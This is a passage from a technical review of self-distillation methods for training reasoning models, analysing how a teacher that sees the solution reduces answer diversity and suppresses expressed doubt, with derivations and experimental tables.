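For each question, the student writes a group of rollouts (eight in the science experiments), and a checker marks each one right or wrong. For each rollout, the procedure draws one of the group's correct rollouts at random and puts it in the teacher's prompt as a demonstration. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that the rollout and the demonstration come from the same student. A common rollout is therefore likely to be paired with a demonstration that resembles it, and it gets a high score because the teacher gives more probability to text similar to its prompt. A rare rollout that is just as correct is mostly paired with demonstrations of other approaches, so it tends to score lower.

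The two-route example shows how this builds up over repeated rounds of training. The teacher still gives probability 0.9 to the route in its prompt and 0.05 each to the other route and to errors. Each round trains the student to the reverse-KL optimum, then draws new demonstrations from the student's correct answers for the next round.

| Round | Demonstrations on route A | Ratio A to B | Probability of route B | Accuracy |
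|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 3.00 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 4.24 | 17.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 80.9% | 5.98 | 13.2% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 7.86 | 10.5% | 93.1% |
| Limit | 91.8% | 11.2 | 7.7% | 93.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes in the first round, while most of the loss of route B comes later. In those later rounds, someone tracking only average accuracy would think the model had nearly stopped changing.

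The ratio levels off because this teacher's preference for the demonstrated route has a fixed size, so the ratio could not exceed 18 even if every demonstration followed route A. An even split between the routes would also persist, but it is unstable because any small preference for one route grows. In this example, that growth happens only if the teacher makes the demonstrated route more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. With a factor of 5, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.24 and then keep falling towards 1. Real teachers are unlikely to even out the routes like this, because they share the student's existing preferences. In small groups, a rare route may also be missing from the demonstrations by chance, which makes the loss of diversity worse.

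Hübotter and colleagues describe a slightly different rule for choosing demonstrations. In their template, a correct rollout serves as its own demonstration, and only a failed one gets a correct rollout from elsewhere in the group. The teacher for a correct route-B rollout is therefore always shown a route-B solution, so it doesn't steer the rollout away from that route partway through. But the loop still operates at the point where the routes diverge, because the rollouts look the same up to there and their demonstrations still follow route A in proportion to its share of correct answers.

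### Two equally good regions

Nicolicioiu and colleagues first tested the idea without a language model. Their toy problem has 100 actions in four equal blocks, and only actions in the first and third blocks earn a reward. The student starts with a bump of probability in each block, with slightly more on one rewarded block than on the other. To imitate a teacher with a demonstration, they draw a correct action from the student and multiply the student's current probabilities by a bell curve centred on that action.

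GRPO kept both rewarded blocks with any penalty for moving away from the starting policy. At every penalty strength, self-distillation collapsed onto the block that was slightly more likely under the starting policy.

That is more than their formula predicts. The formula multiplies the original probability of answer $y$ by $\exp(\bar\imath(y)/(1+\beta))$, where $\bar\imath(y)$ is the average PCMI. As $\beta$ grows, the factor approaches 1 for every answer, so a strong penalty should preserve both blocks.

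The formula assumes a teacher frozen at the original weights and demonstrations from the original model. Neither assumption holds in the toy. Nicolicioiu and colleagues list both among the limits of their analysis, and note that moving teachers and self-generated demonstrations add biases the analysis leaves out. The following simple derivation of a moving teacher's effect is this report's own.

Suppose that a demonstration $c$ multiplies the student's current probabilities $\pi_\theta(y)$ by $e^{i(y;c)}$, up to a constant, and that $i$ does not depend on the weights. In the toy this is exactly what the bell curve does. While the teacher stands still, the best student satisfies

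$$(1+\beta)\log\pi(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y) + \bar\imath(y) + \beta\log\pi_0(y) + \text{const}.$$

For a frozen teacher $\pi_\theta = \pi_0$, which gives the published formula. If the teacher follows the student, training comes to rest only when $\pi = \pi_\theta$. One $\log\pi$ then cancels from each side, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar\imath(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The same result follows from adding up the rounds. Each round adds $\bar\imath$ to the accumulated tilt and divides the total by $1+\beta$, so over many rounds the tilt approaches $\bar\imath/(1+\beta) + \bar\imath/(1+\beta)^2 + \dots = \bar\imath/\beta$. Without a penalty, the tilt grows by $\bar\imath$ every round.

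The table applies both formulas to the two-route example, with the demonstrations held at 75% route A.

| $\beta$ | Ratio A to B, frozen teacher | Ratio A to B, teacher follows student |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 4.24 |
| 0.1 | 4.11 | 96 |
| 0 | 4.24 | grows without limit |

A moving teacher thus makes a very large difference when the penalty is weak and almost none when it is strong. It cannot by itself explain a collapse at every strength, because $1/\beta$ also goes to zero. The redrawn demonstrations must be part of the explanation too.

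Suppose the toy has only its two rewarded blocks, and let $S$ be the log of the factor by which a demonstration raises the odds of its own block over the other. If a share $a$ of the demonstrations comes from the preferred block, they favor that block by $S(2a-1)$. When the log ratio of the blocks' probabilities, $\ell$, is small, $2a-1$ is about $\ell/2$, so the demonstrations push toward the preferred block by about $S\ell/(2\beta)$. This exceeds $\ell$ whenever $\beta < S/2$, and a slight preference then keeps growing.

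$S$ can be large for a bell curve, because the curve's logarithm falls with the square of the distance from its centre, and the centres of the two blocks are 50 actions apart. If we assume a standard deviation of 10 actions, $S$ is 12.5, and the collapse would occur at any $\beta$ below about 6. With a standard deviation of 5, it would occur at any $\beta$ below 25. The toy result fits the theory if all the penalties tried were below the threshold. Nicolicioiu and colleagues conclude that no level of regularisation undoes the loop, but the derivation does not support that. A large enough penalty should preserve both blocks, which would be simple to check.

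Real training often has no explicit penalty, so when the teacher follows the student, the length of the run may be the main limit on the narrowing. SDPO has two ways of stabilising the teacher, and one avoids this by averaging the log-probabilities of the initial and current teachers. With a weight $\alpha$ on the current teacher, the same algebra gives a tilt of $1/(1+\beta-\alpha)$. Hübotter and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.01$, which keeps the teacher almost frozen. The other way uses a running average of the student's weights. It has no lasting anchor to the initial teacher, so in the derivation it delays the tilt without reducing it.

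Their own comparison on programming problems is also evidence of the danger of a teacher that copies the student at every step. With that teacher, the student reached at most 36.1% accuracy before training diverged, compared with 48.8% with a frozen teacher, 49.3% with a running average and 50.6% with the blend. However, accuracy doesn't measure diversity, and training can diverge for reasons unrelated to diversity.

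Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, measured token entropy instead. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions with SDPO's recipe, changing one setting at a time and running each setting once. Entropy collapsed when the current student served as the teacher, and also when they replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with reverse KL. It stayed high when the teacher was a running average of the student, much as it did with a frozen teacher. The derivation predicts the collapse when the current student is the teacher, but the stability with the running average is harder to explain, since that average trailed the student by only about twenty updates. The Jensen–Shannon divergence may be the reason, because by their account it offsets the loss of entropy from privileged information, whereas the derivation assumes reverse KL.

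### Paths through a graph

The teacher in the toy example is a formula, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on their graph task for measuring semantic diversity. In each question, the model must find a path from the start to a target, such as a node named "triangle". Several chains lead out from the start, each made of nodes from one category and ending in a shape. Two chains end in a node with the target's name, and the others end in distractors. For example, a path through pigeon, parrot and sparrow and another through plum and mango could both reach the target and earn the full reward.

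They trained on 16,000 graphs for 1,000 steps, with four rollouts per question and three runs per method. In the training graphs some of the correct paths have 11 nodes and others 15, so a model can do well by learning only the short ones. There were three test sets:

- new graphs of the same kind
- larger graphs, in which every path has 20 nodes
- harder graphs, in which every path has 11 nodes but the chains to one of the two targets have an edge missing

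Besides self-distillation and ordinary GRPO, the experiments included a version of GRPO with an extra reward for diversity. For each rollout, this reward is the share of the other rollouts in its group that used entirely different categories.

With one attempt, self-distillation did well on the familiar graphs and was the best method on the larger ones, but further attempts added little. It solved essentially nothing on the harder graphs, however many attempts it had. Across 64 rollouts, it used the fewest categories. Ordinary GRPO also used relatively few, and the diversity reward raised the number considerably.

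Nicolicioiu and colleagues take the failure on the harder graphs to confirm that the self-distilled model relied entirely on easy routes. The failure is good evidence of a rigid habit, but that habit could also be not checking whether each edge exists. The category count is more direct evidence of narrowing. The low count for ordinary GRPO also shows how far a real reinforcement-learning run can depart from the optimal policy, which would keep correct answers in their original proportions.

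Drawing demonstrations from a model other than the student did not solve the problem when Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried it on the same task. They collected sets of correct paths, each more diverse than the last, from several checkpoints of the GRPO model with the diversity reward, and trained a new student using each set. All the students did well on familiar graphs with eight attempts and poorly on the harder ones. The students' diversity was low whichever set the teacher had used.

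Robert and Qader draw the opposite practical lesson from the same work, advising in their review that demonstrations "must be diverse as well as correct". But diverse demonstrations did not help in the one experiment that tested this.

The result is also hard to explain with the theory. External demonstrations break the loop because their mix no longer depends on the student, and the two-route formula predicts that an even mix would leave the two routes equally likely. Something else must reduce the student's diversity in this experiment. One possible cause is the moving teacher, which Nicolicioiu and colleagues kept. Suppose that 52% of the demonstrations follow one route and 48% another, and that each demonstration multiplies the odds of its own route by 18. With a frozen teacher and $\beta = 0.05$, this imbalance raises the ratio of the first route's probability to the second's by 12%.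 With a teacher that follows the student, it raises the ratio tenfold. Diverse demonstrations would then need to be almost perfectly balanced to protect the rarer route. The easy routes may also give the teacher a clearer signal than the long ones, whatever their share of the demonstrations. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it covers one small model on one artificial task.

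### Science questions

The science questions cover four subjects and come from the SciKnowEval benchmark. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct three times with each method, for up to five hours per run, and sampled sixteen answers per test question. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions solved with one attempt and then with sixteen.

| Subject | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, self-distillation | Olmo, GRPO | Olmo, self-distillation |
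|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 57.2 / 69.3 | 57.5 / 60.3 | 50.2 / 80.9 | 53.4 / 56.4 |
| Chemistry | 76.6 / 87.3 | 78.8 / 86.5 | 59.8 / 85.2 | 79.5 / 83.2 |
| Materials | 79.3 / 82.3 | 78.1 / 80.1 | 74.9 / 79.6 | 76.6 / 84.1 |
| Physics | 74.4 / 95.6 | 76.6 / 88.1 | 63.1 / 90.5 | 67.1 / 78.3 |
| Average | 71.9 / 83.6 | 72.7 / 78.7 | 62.0 / 84.0 | 69.1 / 75.5 |

The results differ widely between subjects. Biology and physics produce most of the gap at sixteen attempts. In chemistry the two methods finish close together, and Olmo's curve under self-distillation is flat mainly because it starts twenty points higher. On materials science with Olmo, self-distillation is ahead at both ends of the curve and gains more from extra attempts than GRPO. Its lead at sixteen attempts is 4.5 points, well outside the spread between runs. The theory allows for such exceptions, because the tilt depends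 on how demonstrations happen to support different answers, but it doesn't predict that materials science would be one.

Olmo's results on biology are at the opposite extreme. Giving the self-distilled model sixteen attempts at each question instead of one raises its score from 53.4% to only 56.4%, so it is either nearly always right or always wrong on almost every question. The GRPO model reaches 80.9% with sixteen attempts, though part of that lead could come from switching between the answer options from one attempt to the next.

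The comparison is between two trained models, both of which had improved greatly. Hübotter and colleagues report that, on the same four subjects, untrained Qwen averaged 47.5% accuracy and untrained Olmo averaged 28.4%. Without the untrained models' results at sixteen attempts, this experiment cannot show whether self-distillation lost any answers that the model could produce before training.

The GRPO baseline may also have benefited from asymmetric clipping, which loosens the limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. Nicolicioiu and colleagues call the baseline standard GRPO, but they used the implementation of Hübotter and colleagues, whose GRPO includes this clipping. Robert and Qader list it among the remedies that protect rare tokens. If the science runs used it, it explains some of the gap at sixteen attempts. If the runs kept SDPO's default settings, the self-distilled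 models were trained with its Jensen–Shannon loss, so the reverse-KL formula describes them only loosely.

One variant tests the theory more closely. Nicolicioiu and colleagues used up to three teachers per rollout instead of one, each with a different correct demonstration, and averaged their losses. This variant produced the 73.4% and 78.5% for Qwen quoted at the start of the report. At sixteen attempts, it scored almost the same as a single teacher, with 78.5% against 78.7% for Qwen and 75.3% against 75.5% for Olmo. The theory predicts this, because averaging the losses gives a less noisy estimate of nearly the same expected loss, and the tilt comes from the expected loss.

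### Token entropy points the wrong way

On the graph task, self-distillation had the lowest token entropy and the lowest diversity. But token entropy did not distinguish ordinary GRPO from GRPO with the diversity reward, although the second used many more categories. On the science questions, token entropy was a misleading guide to diversity, since the GRPO models had the lowest entropy but solved the most questions in sixteen attempts.

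Answer length may explain part of this. Token entropy is an average over positions, while the variety of whole answers depends on the total. In the experiments of Hübotter and colleagues, SDPO's answers were on average 3.2 times shorter than GRPO's, so an SDPO model would need 3.2 times the entropy per token to have as much randomness per answer. A long GRPO answer can have low average entropy because it contains hundreds of near-certain tokens and only a few uncertain ones.

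Zucchet and Linderman measured only token entropy, so the collapses they observed are weaker evidence about diversity than they look. The best available evidence on other kinds of feedback has the same limitation. On programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues found an average entropy of 0.40 when the teacher saw the program's output (such as an error message), 0.41 when it saw a correct solution by the student, and 0.38 when it saw both. Adding the student's original attempt lowered it to 0.23. The researchers conclude that a solution alone also reduces diversity, but that condition had the highest entropy of the four.

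## How a teacher that knows the solution removes expressed uncertainty

The feedback loop depends on which solution the teacher sees, but seeing any full solution also changes how the teacher writes. A person working on an unfamiliar problem tries an approach, doubts it, checks it and sometimes starts again, but doesn't need to do any of this when writing up a known proof. If the student learns to write as though it already had the proof, it may commit to its first approach before it has evidence that the approach works.

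### From no help to a full solution

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how getting help with a problem changed the uncertainty that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B expressed. This is a thinking model, which writes a long deliberation before its answer. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and had it answer them again with different amounts of help. In each answer they counted ten uncertainty markers: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

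| Help in the prompt | Correct | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Correct solution without its deliberation | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full correct solution with its deliberation | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

When the model is given the full solution, its answers become seven times shorter. The markers also become three times rarer relative to length (last column), so the shorter answers only partly explain the drop in markers. The model is not simply copying the style of its prompt either, because the full solution includes a long deliberation of its own.

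Kim and colleagues conclude that the model expresses less uncertainty when the help is more informative. They rank the four conditions by mutual information with an ideal answer, but their argument proves only that the full solution carries at least as much information as either of the two partial kinds of help, not which of those two carries more. The second row also complicates the conclusion, because a solution without its deliberation raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, yet the model deliberated for almost as long as before. The expressed uncertainty mostly disappears when the prompt contains reasoning detailed enough to follow from beginning to end, so knowing the answer may not be enough to remove it.

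Prompting the model to express uncertainty only partly reverses the effect of seeing the solution. When Kim and colleagues left the solution in view but told the model to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, its responses averaged 3,098 tokens and 31.4 uncertainty markers. That rate, about 10 markers per 1,000 tokens, was much closer to the unaided rate, but the responses were still less than a quarter of the unaided length. Using this prompt for the teacher in later self-distillation helped the student slightly, but the student's accuracy still fell substantially.

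### Training on correct answers without doubt

To test whether the confident style does harm, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its own correct answers. One version learned from answers written without help, about 12,000 tokens each, and the other from answers written with the full solution in view, about 2,000 tokens each. On AIME24, a competition with thirty questions, the original model scored 54.79%. It scored 51.04% after training on the unaided answers and 20.21% after training on the solution-guided ones. On MATH500, a much easier set, the scores were 92.19%, 90.93% and 65.52%, in the same order.

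Correct training answers can therefore seriously damage a model, but this comparison doesn't show that the loss of expressed doubt is the cause. The solution-guided answers are also much shorter and may skip steps that the model cannot do without writing them out. The unaided answers are samples of what the model already writes, so training on them should change it little.

An experiment by the same group removes the solution from the comparison. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, instructed five models to reason without expressing doubt, collected 800 correct answers from each, and trained each model on its own. All five lost accuracy on AIME24:

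| Model | Before | After | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 46% |

The percentages for the first three models rest on very few questions. The 80% loss is a fall from five correct answers to one. The two DeepSeek models lost six and eleven questions, which is better evidence, but the 32B model's loss may be overstated. Its starting score of 80% is the best of three sampling settings in the paper's appendix, and it scored only 50% when it always chose the most probable token. In a related experiment, the researchers tested their fine-tuned models with that setting. If they did the same here, much of the 32B model's apparent loss would come from the change in sampling. Still,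 all five models' scores fell, which suggests that a model can lose ability by learning to write without doubt, even when no solution was in the prompt.

### Self-distillation against GRPO in mathematics

Fine-tuning on finished answers is off-policy, so Kim and colleagues also compared SDPO with GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. They kept the teacher at its initial weights. GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME24 from 54.7% to 56.0%. SDPO with a teacher that saw the full solution lowered the score by about 40% on AIME24 and by about 15% on AMC23, an easier competition. (These drops appear to be relative to the starting score.) Removing the deliberation from the solution made the drop smaller, but the model still scored lower than before training.

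Other models followed the same pattern to different degrees. On AIME24, with thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9% and Qwen3-8B lost 12.1%. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct also fell below its starting score. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B improved from 67% to 73% on AMC23 while halving the length of its answers, but fell from 25% to 23% on AIME24. SDPO's higher learning rate does not fully explain the damage, because when Kim and colleagues reduced it tenfold to match GRPO's, the decline was slower but led to the same behaviour.

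The trained DeepSeek models also differed in how much doubt they expressed. A separate language model counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

One pair of answers shows how the missing doubt can matter. The problem is to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The digits in each column must add up to 9, and those in the top row must add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The GRPO model rechecked its work several times and answered 45. The SDPO model derived both conditions but left out the one about the top row when it counted, and answered $10 \times 10 \times 10 = 1000$. Its only check used the sample grid in the question, which meets every condition and so could not expose the mistake.

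The SDPO answer contained no visible contradiction, and Kim and colleagues argue in their work on strategic information allocation that doubt is most useful in such cases. They distinguish corrections that follow a visible contradiction from those that start with doubt alone. In four thinking models, doubt alone prompted 22% to 35% of the successful self-corrections. The six models without thinking training rarely corrected themselves at all.

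These losses conflict with the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported for OPSD, also in mathematics. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the thinking mode, which OPSD turns on for the teacher and off for the student. The student therefore learns from a teacher that deliberates more than it does. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its answers grew longer and its accuracy rose at first, then declined later. With thinking on for both, accuracy declined throughout. OPSD also trains on only the opening of each answer and makes smaller changes to the weights, which may also contribute to the difference.

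### What the teacher rewards at each token

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, trace the loss of doubt to the credit that the teacher gives each token. That credit is the same log ratio as in SDPO. Like the PCMI of a whole answer, it is symmetric, so for a coherent model it also equals

$$\log\frac{\pi(c \mid x, y_{\le t})}{\pi(c \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

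which measures how much easier the solution $c$ becomes to predict once the student has written the token $y_t$. A token that follows from the solution gets positive credit. A word such as "Wait" suggests that the text is about to leave its current path, and if the solution lies along that path, the credit is negative.

Shen and colleagues computed the credit for tokens in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's answers to AIME 2025 questions. Words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds" got high credit, while "Wait", "Maybe", "Alternatively" and "Let" got very low credit. In extreme cases the log ratio was −20 or less, which means the solution made the token hundreds of millions of times less likely. They also show that the credit has the same sign under a broad family of divergences, so reverse KL is not essential.

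The grouping into deliberation and shortcuts is partly a matter of interpretation. "Let" can open a new attempt, as in "Let me check", but it can also open a definition. The very negative credits are also weaker evidence than they seem. The student samples its own tokens, so their expected credit at any position is $-\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p_T)$, which is never positive, whatever the teacher has seen.

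Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the divergence between teacher and student, which was 1.9 to 6.8 times the average on the different forms of the markers. However, markers tend to appear where the model is unsure what to write next. Their token entropy was 1.34, compared with 0.385 over all tokens, and teacher and student have more room to disagree at such positions, whatever the word. Comparing markers with other equally uncertain positions would be more informative.

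Negative credit for unnecessary doubt would do no harm if the teacher also made expressions of doubt more likely where the student needed them. Suppose a student's first approach works on 60% of the problems it cannot tell apart and fails on the other 40%. A teacher given information that the approach works assigns "Wait" a probability of 0.01, and one given information that it fails assigns 0.9. A student trained with forward KL learns the average, about 0.37, and keeps expressing doubt about an approach that often fails. Under reverse KL, it learns the rescaled geometric mean, which is only 0.13. If the teacher assigns "Wait" only 0.05 when the approach fails, even the plain average drops below 0.03.

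In its study of branching points, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a teacher that had the solution and strongly penalised "But wait" in an answer that ended up wrong. A teacher that has the solution can move towards the right answer without saying that it is changing course. The student doesn't have the solution, so it must detect a possible mistake before it can change course.

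Shen and colleagues trained five models using GRPO, both with and without the teacher's credit added to the reward. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, every model's best score was lower with the credit. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, rose from 25.5% to 59.1% with GRPO alone, but only to 34.5% with the credit. The result for Qwen3-8B was similar but needs checking, because the paper reports identical scores on all five benchmarks for a run with the credit's sign reversed.

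Four of the five models still finished above their untrained scores, so the credit mostly limited improvement rather than undoing existing ability. It also didn't always make the models more certain. Token entropy fell to about 0.1 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct but rose above 1 in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Shen and colleagues say that their analysis describes single training steps, not the final result of training.

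### Whether the markers are only style

Much of the doubt in these answers is probably unnecessary. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 examine 320 answers by four thinking models. When a model voiced doubt without visible cause, GPT-5 judged that it was on a wrong path in only 24.4% of cases. In the comparison with SDPO, GRPO also reduced the uncertainty markers in Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and the model's accuracy stayed roughly stable. Shorter and more confident answers could therefore be an improvement, and the lower accuracy could come from some other effect of the training.

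Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising the markers directly. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO, but wherever the student had written one of the ten markers, they replaced its credit $A_t$ with

$$\tilde A_t = \min(A_t, -0.5).$$

The marker therefore lost probability even in a correct answer. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate. This run had no teacher and no privileged information, so penalising the markers is harmful in itself. But the experiment doesn't show that the loss of doubt causes the harm. Penalising ten other common words in correct answers might also disrupt training, and Kim and colleagues report no such control. Length and accuracy also fell less than with SDPO, so SDPO may cause harm in other ways too, although the researchers suggest that their word list may have missed some expressions of doubt.

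One experiment in the work on strategic information allocation changed the text without any training. It blocked nine markers of uncertainty while DeepSeek models with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote their answers. Accuracy fell by around 10%. This figure may understate the importance of doubt because the models sometimes found substitutes, such as "hold on" for "wait". Blocking common words may also disrupt the text in other ways.

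In the other experiment, the researchers cut off failed answers by two Qwen3 base models at various points, inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed answers then reached the right result. Continuing without the phrase also rescued some answers, but almost none when the cut came 90% of the way through. The phrase doesn't identify the error, so it must help by prompting the model to look again. However, the researchers didn't test how many correct answers the phrase would have spoiled. Since most doubts occur on correct paths, the net benefit could be much smaller than 15%.

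Adding doubt does not always help either. The same researchers fine-tuned several models on 800 long answers in which "Wait" appeared 77 times on average. Accuracy on AIME24 rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in some models but fell substantially in others of similar size and starting accuracy. Before fine-tuning, words like "Wait" were plausible outputs for the models that improved but very unlikely ones for the models that got worse. Training a model to express doubt apparently helps only if the model can use that doubt productively.

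Self-distillation does not always reduce markers of uncertainty. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) reports that they became substantially more frequent during OPSD training on all four of its benchmarks. If the OPSD runs paired a thinking teacher with a student whose thinking mode was off, as in the original method, that would explain the increase. Wrong answers also contained more markers than right ones. This fits the view that repeated doubt is a sign of being stuck, but difficult problems produce both more doubt and more errors, so the correlation doesn't show that doubt causes the errors.

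The causal tests together suggest that the uncertainty markers probably affect the model's reasoning. But they do not measure how much of the damage from self-distillation comes from losing these markers, because the solution-guided teacher also shortens the reasoning and leaves out steps.

### Gains in chemistry and losses in mathematics

SDPO also shortens answers to science questions, but there it is more accurate than GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to task coverage, meaning the range of problems in training and how closely the test resembles them. The 2,400 chemistry questions come from only six types, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions come from the same six. The programming benchmark used the same 131 problems for training and testing. In mathematics, the model trained on about 14,000 varied problems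 and was tested on competitions outside the training set. Checking its approach helps a model more on a new kind of problem than on one for which it has learned a reliable routine, such as balancing reactions.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, GRPO scored higher in training. GRPO's answers grew longer as the number of problems increased.

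On competition problems outside the training set, however, SDPO harmed performance most when the training set was smallest. Wider coverage makes SDPO's short answers less effective in training, but it also reduces the harm on new problems. The harm therefore seems to come more from the difference between the training and test problems than from the number of training problems. The experiment cannot fully separate coverage from repetition, since a model given only eight problems trains on each one far more often. A more direct test would train a model with SDPO on some types of chemistry question and measure its accuracy on the others.

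The length limit may also contribute to the contrast. When Kim and colleagues cut the maximum answer length in mathematics from 20,480 tokens to 4,096, SDPO did well early in training, probably because more of its answers finished within the limit. GRPO later reached a comparable training score and stayed ahead on both competitions. A tight limit or a short training run can therefore make confident, concise answers look better.

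### Expressed doubt and distinct answers

Either doubt or diversity can fall without the other, because doubt occurs within a single rollout and diversity is measured across many. Suppose a model starts on the right approach in 60% of rollouts and on a wrong one in 40%, but always notices the mistake and switches. All its rollouts end in the same correct answer. If it stops doubting, 40% of them end in the wrong answer, so it gives two distinct answers instead of one, even though it has lost the ability to correct its mistakes. A model can also write "maybe" many times in every rollout and still reach the same conclusion by the same route each time.

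On harder problems, losing expressed doubt can reduce the range of correct answers a model produces. If its first approach almost always fails, the model has to switch to another to solve the problem. A model that no longer expresses doubt rarely switches, so it may not solve the problem even in many attempts.

Kim and colleagues found that pass@16 was lower after SDPO than after GRPO, and that the gap was larger on AIME24 than on the easier AMC23, which fits this account. But pass@16 also falls when a model becomes less accurate. If the chance of solving a problem drops from 10% to 5% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts drops from 81% to 56%, even if the model still uses the same mix of approaches. The best evidence of narrowing therefore comes from Qwen3-8B with thinking off, whose average accuracy on AIME24 fell by only two points while its pass@16 fell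 by more. This is one model on thirty questions, and the researchers did not count the different approaches in its answers.

Robert and Qader treat both the suppression of doubt and Nicolicioiu and colleagues' feedback loop as evidence for the token-level credit mechanism that Shen and colleagues describe. The two effects may share that cause, but the experimental results differed. Average accuracy rose in the science experiments, although further attempts added less, while it fell in most of the mathematics experiments. Robert and Qader also note that no study has yet tested whether token-level credit can predict which privileged information will cause a collapse. Such a test would need to count distinct approaches across rollouts as well as markers of uncertainty within them.

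## How branching points disappear from long reasoning

A branching point is a position in the text where several continuations are plausible. Models sometimes mark their uncertainty there with words such as "wait" and "maybe", but many branching points involve no expression of doubt, for example when a proof could proceed by induction or by contradiction. A teacher that has seen the solution may strongly favor one continuation, and a student trained to copy it may stop considering the others, whether or not the student ever expressed doubt.

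### Branching points and locked positions

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts branching points with locked positions in computer code. At a locked position, such as after "if n ==", only one value will do. At a branching point, such as the start of a function, a model might reasonably write a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, and each leads to a different program. The model should strongly favour one continuation at a locked position and keep several likely at a branching point.

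Their own method, which uses no privileged information, shows that self-distillation can leave branching intact. The model writes programs at an altered sampling temperature, usually with the least likely tokens cut off, and then trains on them without checking that they work. On a programming benchmark, this raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 from 42.4% to 55.3% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%, so further attempts helped more than before.

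In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues call a position a branching point if its most likely token has a probability below 0.25, locked if that probability is above 0.65, and neutral if it is in between. The lower threshold is strict, because if no token reaches 0.25, at least five must share the probability. An even choice between "Wait" and "So" therefore counts as neutral. Another rule in their appendix, which uses the entropy of the three most likely tokens, would count it as a branching point.

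Both groups call these positions forks. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the word differently, for any position where the teacher and student prefer different tokens, even if each model is nearly certain of its choice.

Long reasoning depends on branching because a model rarely finds the right approach on its first try. At a branching point it can check a step, split the problem into cases or drop an approach that isn't working. Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning also seems to come from training at these points. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked better than training on every token for Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

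### Five thinking models

Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with the full reference solution in its prompt, and the loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The student wrote one answer per problem, cut off at 4,096 tokens. They then tested each model on three competitions of thirty problems each (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with sixteen answers per problem and up to 38,912 tokens per answer.

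| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | 95% interval for the change, in points | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −9.5 to −3.7 | 64.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −8.8 to −2.7 | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9.0 to −2.8 | 80.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −6.5 to −1.0 | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −2.8 to +1.1 | 84.4% | 82.2% |

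All five models lost average accuracy, and the intervals exclude zero for every model except OLMo. The intervals come from resampling the problems, which matters because each competition has only thirty. They don't cover differences between training runs, so Kaur and colleagues repeated each run with two more random seeds. All fifteen runs had lower average accuracy than the untrained model, but the pooled interval for OLMo still included zero.

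*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) reports a similar but smaller decline with the forward-KL method of Zhao and colleagues. After 100 updates with thinking on, three Qwen3 models scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy at the same 38,912-token limit. The choice of divergence is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

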